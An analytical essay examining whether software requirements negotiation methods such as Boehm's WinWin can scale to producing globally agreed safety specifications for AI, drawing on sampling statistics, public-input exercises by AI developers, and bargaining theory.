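# Limits of project-scale requirements negotiation as a model for global AI specifications

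## How software projects negotiate requirements, and why AI specifications invite the comparison

Requirements negotiation is how the stakeholders in a software project settle conflicts between what they each want the system to do. A requirement is a statement of what the system must or must not do. For example, a payroll system must let staff correct an old timecard and must not show one employee's hours to another. A stakeholder is a person or organisation with an interest in how the system behaves, whether or not anyone consults them. Two stakeholders with a special position are the client, who commissions and pays for the system and can refuse to accept it, and the developer, which builds it. The negotiation produces a specification, a written set of requirements that the developer works from and the client checks the finished system against.

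Some AI researchers propose systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Those systems need a specification too, because somebody has to choose the statement that a safety proof will prove. The people a widely used AI system can help or hurt disagree about what that statement should be. Software engineers have spent more than thirty years working out how to turn conflicting demands into one text that everybody accepts, so their methods are a natural precedent to examine.

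Most of those methods descend from WinWin, which Barry Boehm and colleagues developed at the University of Southern California (USC) in the 1990s. *A Systematic Mapping of Software Requirements Negotiation Techniques*, by Tito, Estebanez and colleagues, found ten negotiation techniques in 33 papers, and most of the ten were variations on WinWin.

### Why projects negotiate

A project has more stakeholders than the client and the developer. Boehm, Bose and colleagues (1994), in *Software requirements as negotiated win conditions*, complained that existing methods often neglected the critical needs of everyone except developers, users and customers. They meant the maintainers who repair a system after delivery, the testers, the people who run connected systems and, listed last, "sometimes members of the general public".

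Stakeholders rarely know at the outset exactly what they need. According to Boehm (2000), they arrive with vague and inconsistent statements, and the requirements take shape as they talk. *WinWin Extensions for the Evolutionary Design of Complex Systems*, Boehm's final report to the US military agencies that funded the research, rejects the idea that a complete set of requirements already exists and only needs collecting.

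The strongest party could in principle dictate the result. Boehm's objection to this is practical, and rests on three patterns familiar from failed projects:

- The developer and the client settle for a quick, cheap, sloppy product, and the users lose.
- The developer and the users load the product with marginal features at the client's expense.
- The client and the users push competing developers into a bidding war, and the winning developer cannot do the work for the price.

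In each case the two apparent winners also lose. Sloppy products ruin the developer's reputation, and the client has to pay for them again. The extra features use up the budget for essential ones. The underpriced bid produces an inadequate system. Boehm derives a management principle from this, called Theory W: a project succeeds if and only if it makes winners of all its "success-critical" stakeholders.

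That strong claim depends on the fact that the losing party in a commercial project can spoil things for the others. Users can ignore the system, clients can stop paying, and developers can deliver poor work. Where a party has no such power, the argument that excluding it will backfire is much weaker, and any case for including it has to be moral or political.

### The WinWin cycle

In *The WinWin Approach*, Boehm and Kitapci describe the method as a cycle with four kinds of record: win conditions, issues, options and agreements. The organisers first identify the success-critical stakeholders. Each stakeholder then enters win conditions, which are the things they need from the project to count it a success. If everyone concurs with a win condition, it becomes an agreement immediately. Anyone who does not concur records an issue stating the conflict. The stakeholders then propose, compare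 and revise options for resolving the issue, and an option becomes an agreement once they all concur.

One of their worked examples is a web-based system to replace paper timecards. One win condition was entry by web, card swipe, or both. The administrator raised the issue that card readers meant buying and integrating extra hardware on a limited budget. Someone proposed building the web interface first and leaving card readers for later. The stakeholders accepted, and the disputed win condition became two requirements, a web interface now and the ability to add card readers in future. In another example, one party needs the system to run on Windows and another needs it to run on UNIX. An acceptable option might be to write it for the Java Virtual Machine, a layer of software that lets the same program run on both. This would give both parties what they asked for, whereas the timecard agreement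 makes the people who wanted card readers wait.

In the later version of the method, EasyWinWin, a moderator uses meeting software to lead the group through the cycle. In Boehm's description of a session, participants type their interests anonymously for 30 to 60 minutes and produce between 100 and 300 ideas. The moderator then asks each person in turn to frame a win condition aloud from the comments on their screen. The group discusses the wording until everybody understands it, but nobody may argue for or against the condition yet. The group also writes a glossary of terms that have special meanings in the project.

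Each participant then votes by scoring every win condition from 1 to 10 for importance and for how easy it would be to build. The software marks items in red where the scores diverge, and the moderator asks why someone might rate such an item high or low, without asking anyone to reveal their own vote. This resolves some disagreements that came from an ambiguous phrase or a fact that only one party knew. The group settles the rest by persuasion, lobbying and trading concessions. Boehm and Kitapci report that a typical negotiation with ten or more stakeholders yields more than 100 win conditions, 50 issues, 50 options and 100 agreements.

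The method has an explicit stopping rule. The stakeholders have reached what Boehm and Kitapci call the WinWin equilibrium when two things hold:

1. For every win condition there is an agreement that covers it.
2. No issue is open.

Every stakeholder holds a veto, because an agreement needs all of them to concur. Any one of them can prolong the negotiation indefinitely by withholding consent, or reopen a finished one by raising a new issue with a conflicting win condition, which takes the group out of equilibrium. However, stakeholders do not expect to get everything they want, only what the agreements promise them.

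The stakeholders can also agree that some issue can't be resolved and disband the project. Boehm and Kitapci think it far better to discover this before building the system than after. Being able to disband makes the veto tolerable, because the disagreement outcome, meaning what each party gets if the negotiation fails, is roughly the situation they were in before they met, with the office still using paper timecards.

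### The project record

Boehm's group tested the method mainly on its own students. Egyed and Boehm (1999), in *Comparing software system requirements negotiation patterns*, compared two years of projects at USC. In 1995, 23 three-person teams negotiated requirements for a hypothetical library system, and in 1996, 14 six-person teams negotiated them for real digital library systems. The realistic projects took longer to resolve conflicts and develop options, and their results varied more from team to team. In both years, some stakeholder roles contributed far more than others. Users and customers were most active when the group was stating goals, while developers were most active when it was looking for conflicts and ways around them. Because the teams doubled in size in the same year that the projects became real, the comparison does not show how much of the slowdown came from real stakes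 and how much from larger teams.

In the 1996 projects, the clients were USC librarians who wanted archives for materials such as medieval manuscripts, student films and stereoscopic slides. To avoid disrupting the library, the organisers had students enter the users' win conditions on the librarians' behalf. Other members of the same team spoke for the customer and the developer. Some agreements later broke down because the librarians saw the prototypes and wanted to change the requirements. Boehm reports that the following year's teams built their prototypes while they were still negotiating and had fewer such breakdowns.

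By 2000 the group had supported more than 100 negotiations with real clients at USC and Columbia University, and the clients' average ratings of the projects stayed above 4 out of 5. Boehm and Egyed (1998), in *Software requirements negotiation*, found that WinWin made the participants more cooperative and reduced friction. They also found that no one raised an issue about most of the win conditions, which helps explain why a rule requiring unanimity worked. The students and the librarians both wanted a working archive by the end of the course, and they had a limited number of things to disagree about.

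The evidence from outside universities is thinner. Several defence contractors and military organisations tried the third version of the WinWin software but did not adopt it for regular use, partly because it enforced the procedure too strictly. To correct a typing error in a text that was up for a vote, users had to deactivate every linked record and copy the contents into new ones. EasyWinWin relaxed these rules and did better with companies. But Tito and colleagues found that researchers had applied most of the techniques only in academic settings, and concluded that little is known about how well industry accepts them.

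The largest case in the record predates the WinWin software. Boehm had earlier managed projects at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and had applied the WinWin approach by hand to its $100 million STARS programme. The parties, roughly a dozen organisations, were three prime contractors and their three commercial counterparts, one user representative each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, DARPA's own customers and contract managers, and several research and support contractors. They met every month. Boehm recalls that each meeting's agreement felt like three steps forward, but by the next meeting they had taken two steps back because the participants had gone home and "reinterpreted" what they had agreed. They took six months to reach a shared vision that the prime contractors could write into their plans.

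Boehm blamed the gaps between meetings, and estimated that software for negotiating at any time and from anywhere could have cut the six months to one or two. He may have been right, but these were professionals who shared a funder and a programme and met regularly, and they still left the same meetings with different ideas of what they had agreed.

Language models have started to take over some of the roles in such methods. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each AI agent argues for a different quality of the planned software. One might argue for thorough safety checks on a vehicle's sensors, while another defends the tight time limit for planning the vehicle's next move. Earlier systems of this type merged the requirements without recording which ones had lost. The *ArgRE* system uses a formal model of argument in the negotiation to accept or reject each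 requirement explicitly, so an auditor can follow the result.

### Safety specifications for AI

The proposal that makes this history relevant to AI goes by the name of guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, start from the limits of testing. Testers can find dangerous behaviour in an AI system, but a failure to find any does not show that there is none. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users got round its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues want the developers of safety-critical AI systems to supply a quantitative guarantee, as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants must, and they propose to obtain it from three components:

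- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. It has to represent its own uncertainty.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is the component that proves that the system meets the safety specification in the world model, or puts an upper bound on the probability that it does not.

Even a flawless proof offers no protection if the world model is wrong or the safety specification permits something terrible.

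Much of the paper is about the technical difficulty of building these components, but its formal definition includes a political condition. The safety specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation". Dalrymple and colleagues also count openness to outsiders among the approach's main benefits. A regulator or a member of the public can inspect a written specification and challenge its assumptions, which nobody can do with a training process that the developer keeps secret. Parties who distrust each other can check the same proof. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties, several of which became possible because each side could verify the other's actions.

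So the specification, like the agreements in WinWin, records what a group of people with different interests has decided to accept. But its wording matters more than theirs. After the library projects, Boehm concluded that the most important product of a negotiation was a group with enough trust and shared vision to adapt to surprises, and that a rigorous specification mattered less. A verifier cannot rely on trust between the parties because it checks the system only against the text.

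Writing an AI specification is hard even before anyone disagrees about it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never give "harmful" advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people dispute the borderline cases. Another of their examples is a medical agent whose specification requires precise diagnoses and effective treatment recommendations. No patient would object to those goals, but disagreement begins when someone has to specify how much risk is acceptable, and to whom.

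*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls human disagreement about how AI systems should behave "a fundamentally unsolvable problem", but says there are principled ways to manage it. It names processes for balancing people's opinions as a key research direction.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder sponsored by the British government, is putting £59 million into a programme on AI with quantitative safety guarantees. In October 2024, its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months, to work on the programme's social and political side. ARIA asked for tools that would let representative groups deliberate about safety specifications and risk thresholds, and for "bargaining solutions", mathematical rules for choosing an outcome when stakeholders' goals and tolerance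 for risk are irreconcilable. It also asked for ways to elicit societal risk curves, which plot how often a society will tolerate accidents against the number of people they kill. Engineers already use such curves for nuclear power and aviation.

The programme has kept this aim, though it has since changed course in several respects, partly because ARIA now thinks timely international consensus on its original plan is less likely. Ammann's programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, again lists preference elicitation, deliberation over acceptable risks and bargaining solutions among the open problems. The stated goal is a specification "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

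### A rule for medical advice

Ammann also describes a form that a safety specification can take: an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Applied to an AI system that receives a medical question and can either answer it or decline, this gives a simple rule:

P(serious harm | answer) − P(serious harm | decline) ≤ δ

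The left-hand side is the added risk of serious harm when the system answers instead of declining. The threshold δ (delta) is the largest added risk the rule allows. The rule compares answering with declining because a person who gets no answer is not necessarily safe. They may see a doctor, guess, or do nothing.

Suppose people ask the same question in two places, one with doctors available and one without. The figures below are invented and show cases of serious harm per million people who ask, with δ set at 1 per million.

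| Who is asking | Harm if the system answers | Harm if it declines | Added risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with access to a doctor | 12 | 10 | +2 | Barred |
| People without access to a doctor | 12 | 40 | −28 | Allowed |
| Both groups, in equal numbers | 12 | 25 | −13 | Allowed for both |

The answer is of the same quality in both places, but the alternative differs. People with doctors do slightly better if the system sends them away, and people without doctors do much worse. If the rule applies to each group separately, it bars the answer for people with doctors and allows it for people without. If it applies to the average, it allows the answer everywhere, and people with doctors bear an extra risk of 2 per million, twice what the threshold would permit for them as a separate group. This holds even if the groups differ in size, because on these figures the average stays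 within the threshold until people with doctors make up more than 29 in every 30 of those who ask.

The world model supplies the four probabilities for the two groups, and the verifier checks the inequality. But the safety specification has to set δ, define serious harm, and establish whether the rule applies to each group separately or to everyone together. The two groups have opposite interests in at least one of these choices. If the system cannot tell who has a doctor, it has to treat everyone alike, and a strict rule protects one group by withholding help from the other.

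In a software project, this would be a routine matter for WinWin. One stakeholder's win condition is that the system adds no more than 1 per million to anyone's risk, and another's is that it answers people who have no other source of help. The parties would record the conflict as an issue and could easily list options. The developer could have the system ask users whether they can see a doctor, and apply the rule accordingly. The parties could raise δ to 2 per million, which would allow the answer for everyone and make explicit the risk that people with doctors are accepting. They could also use the average risk instead and offer people with doctors something in return. Two representatives who knew their own side's interests might well settle it in an afternoon.

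### What the method relies on

They could do so because of conditions that the WinWin projects met with little effort. The parties were few, and the organisers knew who they were: three to six people on a student team, ten or more stakeholders in a typical EasyWinWin negotiation, about a dozen organisations in STARS. A client wanted a particular system and could reject a bad one. In commercial use, the parties put their agreements into the project contract, so a party that did not get what it was promised could hold someone to the agreement.

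The method also requires stakeholders to be present or reachable. On the library projects, the librarians were sometimes unavailable for critical decisions, and the teams had to redo work. Stakeholders must also act in good faith. Anonymous brainstorming makes it easier to be candid with a superior in the room, but nothing in the cycle detects a stakeholder who overstates a need or raises an issue to stall. Boehm advised making sure that stakeholders are "representative, empowered, knowledgeable, collaborative, and committed", and he notes that this often means screening them before the negotiation begins.

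Finally, the parties have to be able to understand what they are agreeing to. A project's negotiation ends with sign-off, when a party accepts that the written specification states what it agreed to. The glossary and the discussion of each win condition's wording are meant to make that acceptance informed. In the second year of the library projects, the students rewrote their system descriptions with the clients in mind, and one client who looked through the result could see that it included everything she or he had expected.

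## Finding and hearing the parties when there are billions

A requirements negotiation starts from a list of stakeholders, which the organisers of the USC library projects could easily draw up. An AI system that answers medical questions can affect anyone who consults it and any patient whose doctor does. If the system is available everywhere, its stakeholders are the world's population, about 8.2 billion people. Some of the work of finding and hearing them becomes impossible at that size, though other parts are hardly more difficult than in a single town.

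### What grows with population

Conflicts arise between parties, so the organisers have to consider every pair, and n parties form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A dozen organisations, as in the STARS programme, form 66 pairs, which a meeting could cover in a day. The world's population forms about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ pairs, and a computer checking a million of them a second would need about a million years.

That figure overstates the difficulty, because people share interests. Hundreds of millions of people with a doctor nearby may want the same threshold δ in the medical-advice rule for the same reason, and the organisers could learn that reason from any one of them. If people worldwide held only 20 distinct positions on the rule, there would be 190 pairs to examine, which an ordinary project could manage. But nobody knows the number of distinct positions in advance. A larger population also contains more unusual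 circumstances, such as rare illnesses and religious rules about treatment, so the number grows with the population, even if slowly.

How many people hold a common view is much easier to find out. Suppose the organisers pick 1,000 people at random and ask whether δ should be 1 per million or lower. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share who say yes and n is the number of people in the sample. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, and for 1,000 people it is then about 3 points either way. The size of the population does not appear in the formula. A correction for small populations would narrow the margin from 3.1 points to 2.9 in a town of 10,000, and for anything larger than a city it makes no practical difference.

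The same sample is poor at finding small groups. If a group makes up a share s of the population, a random sample of n people has a (1 − s)ⁿ chance of including none of its members. A group that makes up 0.1% of the world's population has more people than Denmark, but a sample of 1,000 has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of missing it entirely.

| Share of the world | Number of people | Chance that 1,000 people include none of them | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
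|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | under 0.01% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million | 37% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 90% | about 30,000 |
| 0.0001% | 8,200 | 99.9% | about 3 million |

If the world consisted of 1,000 groups of 8.2 million people, a random sample of 1,000 people would on average miss 368 of the groups, which together have about 3 billion members. Hearing from one member of a group also doesn't establish what the group thinks. To estimate the majority view within one group to ±3 points, the organisers would need about 1,000 of its members. Because each group is only 0.1% of the population, that would take a random sample of about a million people.

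Small groups matter because they can bear most of the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 0.1% of the people who ask a medical question have a metabolic disorder that makes the usual drug dangerous, and that for them the system's answer adds 5,000 cases of serious harm per million. In the earlier example, answering prevented an average of 13 cases per million across people with and without doctors. Including this group lowers that average to 8, so a rule based only on the average still allows the answer, even though the added harm to people with the disorder is 5,000 times the threshold.

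A poll about δ could easily miss this conflict even if one of them took part. WinWin projects catch such conflicts because the parties read each other's win conditions. People normally answer a poll alone, and someone else chooses the questions. Unless the questionnaire mentions the disorder or leaves room to describe it, the respondent's answer is counted as one more opinion about an acceptable number.

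A poll also doesn't obtain anyone's consent. Stakeholders in a WinWin negotiation accept an agreement on their own behalf, while each respondent to a random global poll of 1,000 statistically represents 8.2 million people who never asked the respondent to accept anything for them. Even if all 1,000 respondents approve a rule, the share of the population that objects could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 25 million people, any one of whom could block a WinWin agreement.

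### What engineers learned from larger systems

Software engineers faced a smaller version of the identification problem well before AI developers did. *StakeNet* (2010) observes that many projects fail because they overlook stakeholders or involve the wrong representatives of important groups, and it proposes finding stakeholders through referrals. The organisers ask known stakeholders to name others and rate how much influence each has on the project, then ask the people named to do the same. The answers form a network, and the organisers use its structure to rank the stakeholders.

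Soo Ling Lim and Anthony Finkelstein (2012), in *StakeRare*, extended referral to collecting requirements. Each stakeholder rates a list of requirements, and software suggests others that mattered to people with similar ratings, much as online shops recommend products. Lim and Finkelstein tried the method on a university's project to replace its access-control, library and identity-card systems, which had about 30,000 users. They surveyed and interviewed 87 stakeholders. The resulting list was more complete and better prioritised than the one the project had produced with its existing method, and took a fraction of the time.

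Eighty-seven people could be enough for 30,000 because Lim and Finkelstein were looking for roles. R-bloggers' *Prioritizing project stakeholders using social network metrics* gives examples from a similar system: the head of the library wants to control access to its facilities, a student representative may care about privacy, and even a "criminal" cares how easy the controls are to bypass. A random sample of 87 would almost certainly have missed the head of the library. Referral finds that person at once because everybody on the project knows the library has a head.

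Referral is therefore better than polling at finding small groups, and it could work for parts of the AI problem. Doctors could lead the organisers to patient associations, and through them to people with rare disorders. But a chain of referrals only reaches people somebody thinks to name. This is less of a problem at a university, which has an organisation chart to start from and whose members deal with each other. StakeRare also gives more weight to the ratings of influential stakeholders, which is sensible for an access card. With the medical-advice rule, a health ministry would receive many nominations, while a farmer two days' travel from a clinic might receive none despite having more at stake in whether the system answers.

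For products with users outside the organisation, engineers have turned to crowd-based requirements engineering. Groen, Seyff and colleagues describe it as a way for developers to engage many stakeholders with the help of automation. Any stakeholder can contribute, but the approach concentrates on users, so it suits a phone app better than a medical system whose advice reaches patients through somebody else.

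Collecting more requirements creates another difficulty, because requirements affect one another. A bigger battery, for example, makes it harder to keep a phone thin. *Can We Beat the Complexity of Very Large-Scale Requirements Engineering?* (Regnell, Berntsson Svensson and Wnuk, 2008) draws on experience at the phone maker Sony Ericsson to sort projects by the order of magnitude of their requirements. With about ten requirements, engineers can keep track of every interdependency. With a hundred, they can still do so with considerable effort. With a thousand, they can only manage interdependencies between bundles of related requirements, and with ten thousand, they can't manage even those. The difficulty grows this quickly because ten requirements form 45 pairs, while ten thousand form about 50 million. The typical WinWin negotiation has just over 100 win conditions, so checking every interdependency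 is laborious but possible. Sony Ericsson could cope with far more requirements because it alone decided what went into the phone and could drop whatever did not fit.

The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University went further in its 2006 report *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems*, written after the US Army asked how anyone could build systems with billions of lines of code. The report expects the requirements of such systems to conflict and to be partly unknowable, since the stakeholders are too varied to share one view of the system and their needs change once they start using it. It compares such a system to a city, which nobody specifies in advance. People build in a city over decades under building codes and planning rules, and it keeps working while they disagree. On this view, a system of that size never reaches the WinWin equilibrium. A city can function with conflicting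 by-laws, but a safety proof needs a consistent specification, because no system can satisfy one that contradicts itself.

### Asking the public how AI should behave

AI developers who want outside views on their models' behaviour have mostly relied on samples of around a thousand people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an early and influential exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a San Francisco organisation that works on public input into technology. They recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the national population in age, gender, income and location (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The aim was to write a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language that a developer trains a model to follow.

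The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant items, which left 275 statements. A typical participant voted on only a small fraction of these. The researchers counted a statement as irrelevant if a constitution could not make a model do what it described, and they removed a demand that the AI report illegal activity for this reason.

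To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues grouped the participants by their voting patterns, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72. They set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

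Multiplying the shares stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one, provided the smaller one is big enough to show up as a group. A lone participant with a rare disability is placed in one of the two clusters, and their dissent barely changes that cluster's score. Minority concerns can still be adopted if the majority sympathises with them. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added a principle on respect for disability rights that came out of this research. In the experiment, the model with the public constitution showed less social bias on nine dimensions than a model with Anthropic's constitution, and did equally well at language and mathematics.

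Huang and colleagues also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because such people had produced unusable data in a pilot. Worldwide, this filter would exclude a great many people. *Conditional Values* (2026) analyses answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running study of attitudes. Asked whether artificial intelligence was good or bad for humanity, 4,730 respondents, more than one in nine, had not heard of it. People who have not heard of AI can still have a strong interest in what an AI system tells their local nurse.

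For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited a more international sample of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third were in the United States, and all could read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings. They did not read the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and found that people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

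Researchers and a reasoning model then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, which went to internal review. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content. OpenAI held back proposals to allow erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. The reviewers had reason to be cautious, because someone ranking answers to a single prompt is not thinking about what happens when millions of people can request targeted propaganda. But OpenAI did not show participants the final amendments, and it acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted what they meant. In a software project, the stakeholders would have seen the wording before anyone adopted it.

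The successor to this exercise is useful because it recorded the conflicts. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published, in *CoVal*, about 15,000 criteria that the same participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some criteria required the model to leave out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others required it to explain the Islamic context. The full dataset keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, mutually compatible criteria per prompt, and for this prompt it includes neither demand about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

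Hitzig and colleagues then asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the study, to rank fresh responses to 140 of the prompts. Scores from the full set of criteria matched the crowd's overall ordering on 75% of comparisons, and scores from the shorter set, which left out the conflicting demands, matched it on 76%. Dropping those demands did not lower the score because the test measured agreement with the crowd as a whole. A developer who judged a specification by how well it predicts average preferences could not tell which groups' objections had disappeared from it. CoVal did not itself change the Model Spec, and Hitzig and colleagues present it as a tool for diagnosing how models behave.

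The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP's) own surveys, the Global Dialogues, reach more countries. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds, in which more than 6,000 people in 70 countries answered questions through an online deliberation tool. It reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and that 67% use AI for emotional support at least once a month. The results are used more to test AI models than to set rules for them. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, describes using the answers to check how accurately language models predict the views of particular groups in different cultures.

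The Index describes its respondents as a representative sample of the globe, but a paper from within CIP gives reason to doubt this. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) scores a sample by how much of it falls into the right demographic categories. If 70% of a sample lives in cities but only half the population does, a fifth of the sample is in the wrong category and the score is 0.8. The Global Dialogues score 0.99 for gender and 0.83 for continent. When the categories combine country, gender and age, their average score falls to 0.34, while the maximum for any sample of 1,000 is about 0.79.

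Weighting the answers can correct part of the imbalance, but it makes the results less precise. Hadfield and Konya calculate that a weighted round of about 1,000 people carries as much information as a random sample of 189, which would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. For categories that combine country with urban or rural residence, the equivalent is a sample of 96 with a margin of 10 points, mainly because online surveys reach so few people in the countryside. Weighting also cannot represent a group from which nobody took part. This is a serious gap for the medical-advice rule, since people without a doctor are more likely to live where these surveys recruit least. The World Values Survey recruits by random sampling and reaches far more people, but it scores even lower on country, gender and age because each round leaves out most of the world's countries.

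Surveying more people does not necessarily give precise results for small groups either. Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans and could report national figures to within 0.6 points, but the margin of error for Wyoming was 9.1 points. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to speak to people in 159 countries and 70 languages. Open-ended interviews can bring up concerns that no questionnaire writer would think of, but these were conducted only with Claude users.

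### The case that a good sample is enough

Defenders of sampling can reply that most of these faults come from poor execution. Democracies make rules for millions of people without asking each of them, and a few hundred well-chosen people may be able to raise every consideration relevant to a negotiation. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, gives an example in *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025). In 2024, AI-generated advertisements were defrauding large numbers of Taiwanese. The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers, and 447 people who mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation deliberated in groups of ten. They looked for proposals that people with different views could all find reasonable. Within months new laws had unanimous support in parliament, and by Tang's account the advertisements were gone by 2025.

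Deliberation in small groups answers one objection to polling, because participants hear each other's demands and can object to them. Organisers can also give minority groups extra places. Hadfield and Konya suggest allocating places in proportion to the square root of each group's size, so that a group one hundredth the size of another gets a tenth as many places, instead of a hundredth. People also seem to disagree less than one might fear. OpenAI's participants mostly agreed with its existing rules, and Anthropic found that Americans' views on AI did not differ sharply by party, region or education on most questions.

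Extra places help only the groups that the organisers already know to look for. Undocumented migrants and people with an undiagnosed disorder are harder to list than census categories such as age and region. A panel of 447 randomly chosen people has a 64% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. If the organisers ran a referral search like Lim and Finkelstein's before drawing the sample, they would find some of the missing groups. Combining the search with random selection would be considerably better than using either alone.

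The evidence of agreement is weaker than it looks, because it comes from questions on which respondents had little to lose. OpenAI notes that its participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. Nearly everyone wants an AI system to give accurate medical answers, but they may disagree about whether people with doctors should accept an added risk of 2 per million so that people without doctors get an answer. None of these exercises included a question like this for the people on both sides.

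Taiwan's panel did face a practical decision, but it didn't need the authority to make it, because parliament passed the laws and voters can replace parliament. The scammers, who stood to lose most, had no claim to a place on the panel. A panel on the medical-advice rule would advise on a choice between two groups with equally legitimate interests, and if its members came from all over the world, no legislature would give its answer authority.

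The philosopher Iason Gabriel, whom Huang and colleagues cite, offers the best reply on consent. He argues that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a procedure they consider fair. That may well be true of an independent panel chosen by lottery. But people must know that the procedure exists, which rules out many people who have not heard of AI, and they must trust whoever runs it. Only 15% of the Americans in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution listed. In its own exercise, OpenAI selected the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which amendments to adopt.

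## Reaching agreement when everyone holds a veto

Even if the organisers found every stakeholder and knew exactly what each one wanted, they would still need a decision rule for turning those preferences into one specification. WinWin's rule is unanimity, because the negotiation ends only when nobody has an open issue. A dozen organisations reached unanimity in STARS, but it gets much harder as the number of parties grows.

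### The odds of unanimity

If each of n parties accepts a draft with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is pⁿ. The middle column below gives this chance for p = 0.99. The last column gives the probability of refusal per party at which unanimity has a 50% chance.

| Parties | Chance that all accept if p = 0.99 | Refusal rate that gives even odds |
|---|---|---|
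| 12 | 89% | 1 in 18 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 8.2 billion | effectively zero | 1 in 12 billion |

People often refuse for shared reasons, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose 1,000 people belong to 20 blocs, everyone in a bloc decides alike, and each bloc has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance of unanimity rises to 0.99²⁰, or 82%. But if each person also has a 1-in-1,000 chance of refusing for a personal reason, it drops to 30%. Across the world's population, even a one-in-a-million chance would produce about 8,200 such refusals.

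The calculation also treats the draft as fixed, but negotiators revise it. If a dozen parties get two attempts at the same odds, the chance that at least one draft passes is nearly 99%. A thousand parties would need about 16,000 attempts for an even chance. Negotiators do better than that because they learn from each refusal. In the timecard project, the others learned what to change from the administrator's objection to card readers. Revision works well when the objection is about wording or a mistaken fact. It helps less when two parties want different values of δ and have nothing to trade, and any change that satisfies one party may lose another's consent.

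### When a worthwhile agreement fails

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) proves that the Coase theorem, under which people who can bargain freely reach the efficient outcome, fails in large groups. The proof concerns a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent. Each person knows what a yes is worth to them, which may be a negative amount, but the organisers do not, and knowing one person's value doesn't help predict another's. Under mild further conditions, the probability that the group says yes to something worthwhile falls to zero as the group grows. The paper gives an example in which this happens even though everybody knows that a yes is worthwhile.

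Suppose, for example, that a programme of independent checks on AI medical answers would cost $10 per person, and each person is equally likely to value it at $30 or at $5. Everyone states a value, and the programme goes ahead if the stated values together cover the total cost. People who say $5 pay $5, and people who say $30 split the rest equally.

With two people, each does better by being honest. Someone who values the programme at $30 and says so is sure to get it, and pays $10 or $15 depending on the other person's answer. Saying $5 would reduce the payment to $5, but half the time the other person would also say $5 and there would be no programme. On average, honesty leaves this person $17.50 better off, compared with $12.50 for understating.

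With 1,000 people, about 500 value the programme at $30, and it goes ahead as long as 200 of them say so. One person who understates this value saves about $10 and has almost no effect on the outcome. The other 499 can reason the same way, and if more than about 300 of them understate, the programme fails.

Changing the payment scheme doesn't solve this as long as everyone can refuse and the participants have to cover the cost themselves. Nobody who values the programme at $5 will agree to pay more than that. The organisers can charge other people more only if understating its value to them would put the programme at risk, and in a large group one person's answer hardly affects the outcome. So the organisers can collect little more than $5 of the $10 cost per person.

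Like this programme, a single safety specification applies to everybody, and its benefits and burdens fall unevenly. In the medical-advice example, answering everyone raises the risk slightly for people who have doctors and reduces it greatly for people who don't. People with doctors might accept the added risk in return for compensation, but only each person knows how much would be enough, and each has a reason to ask for more.

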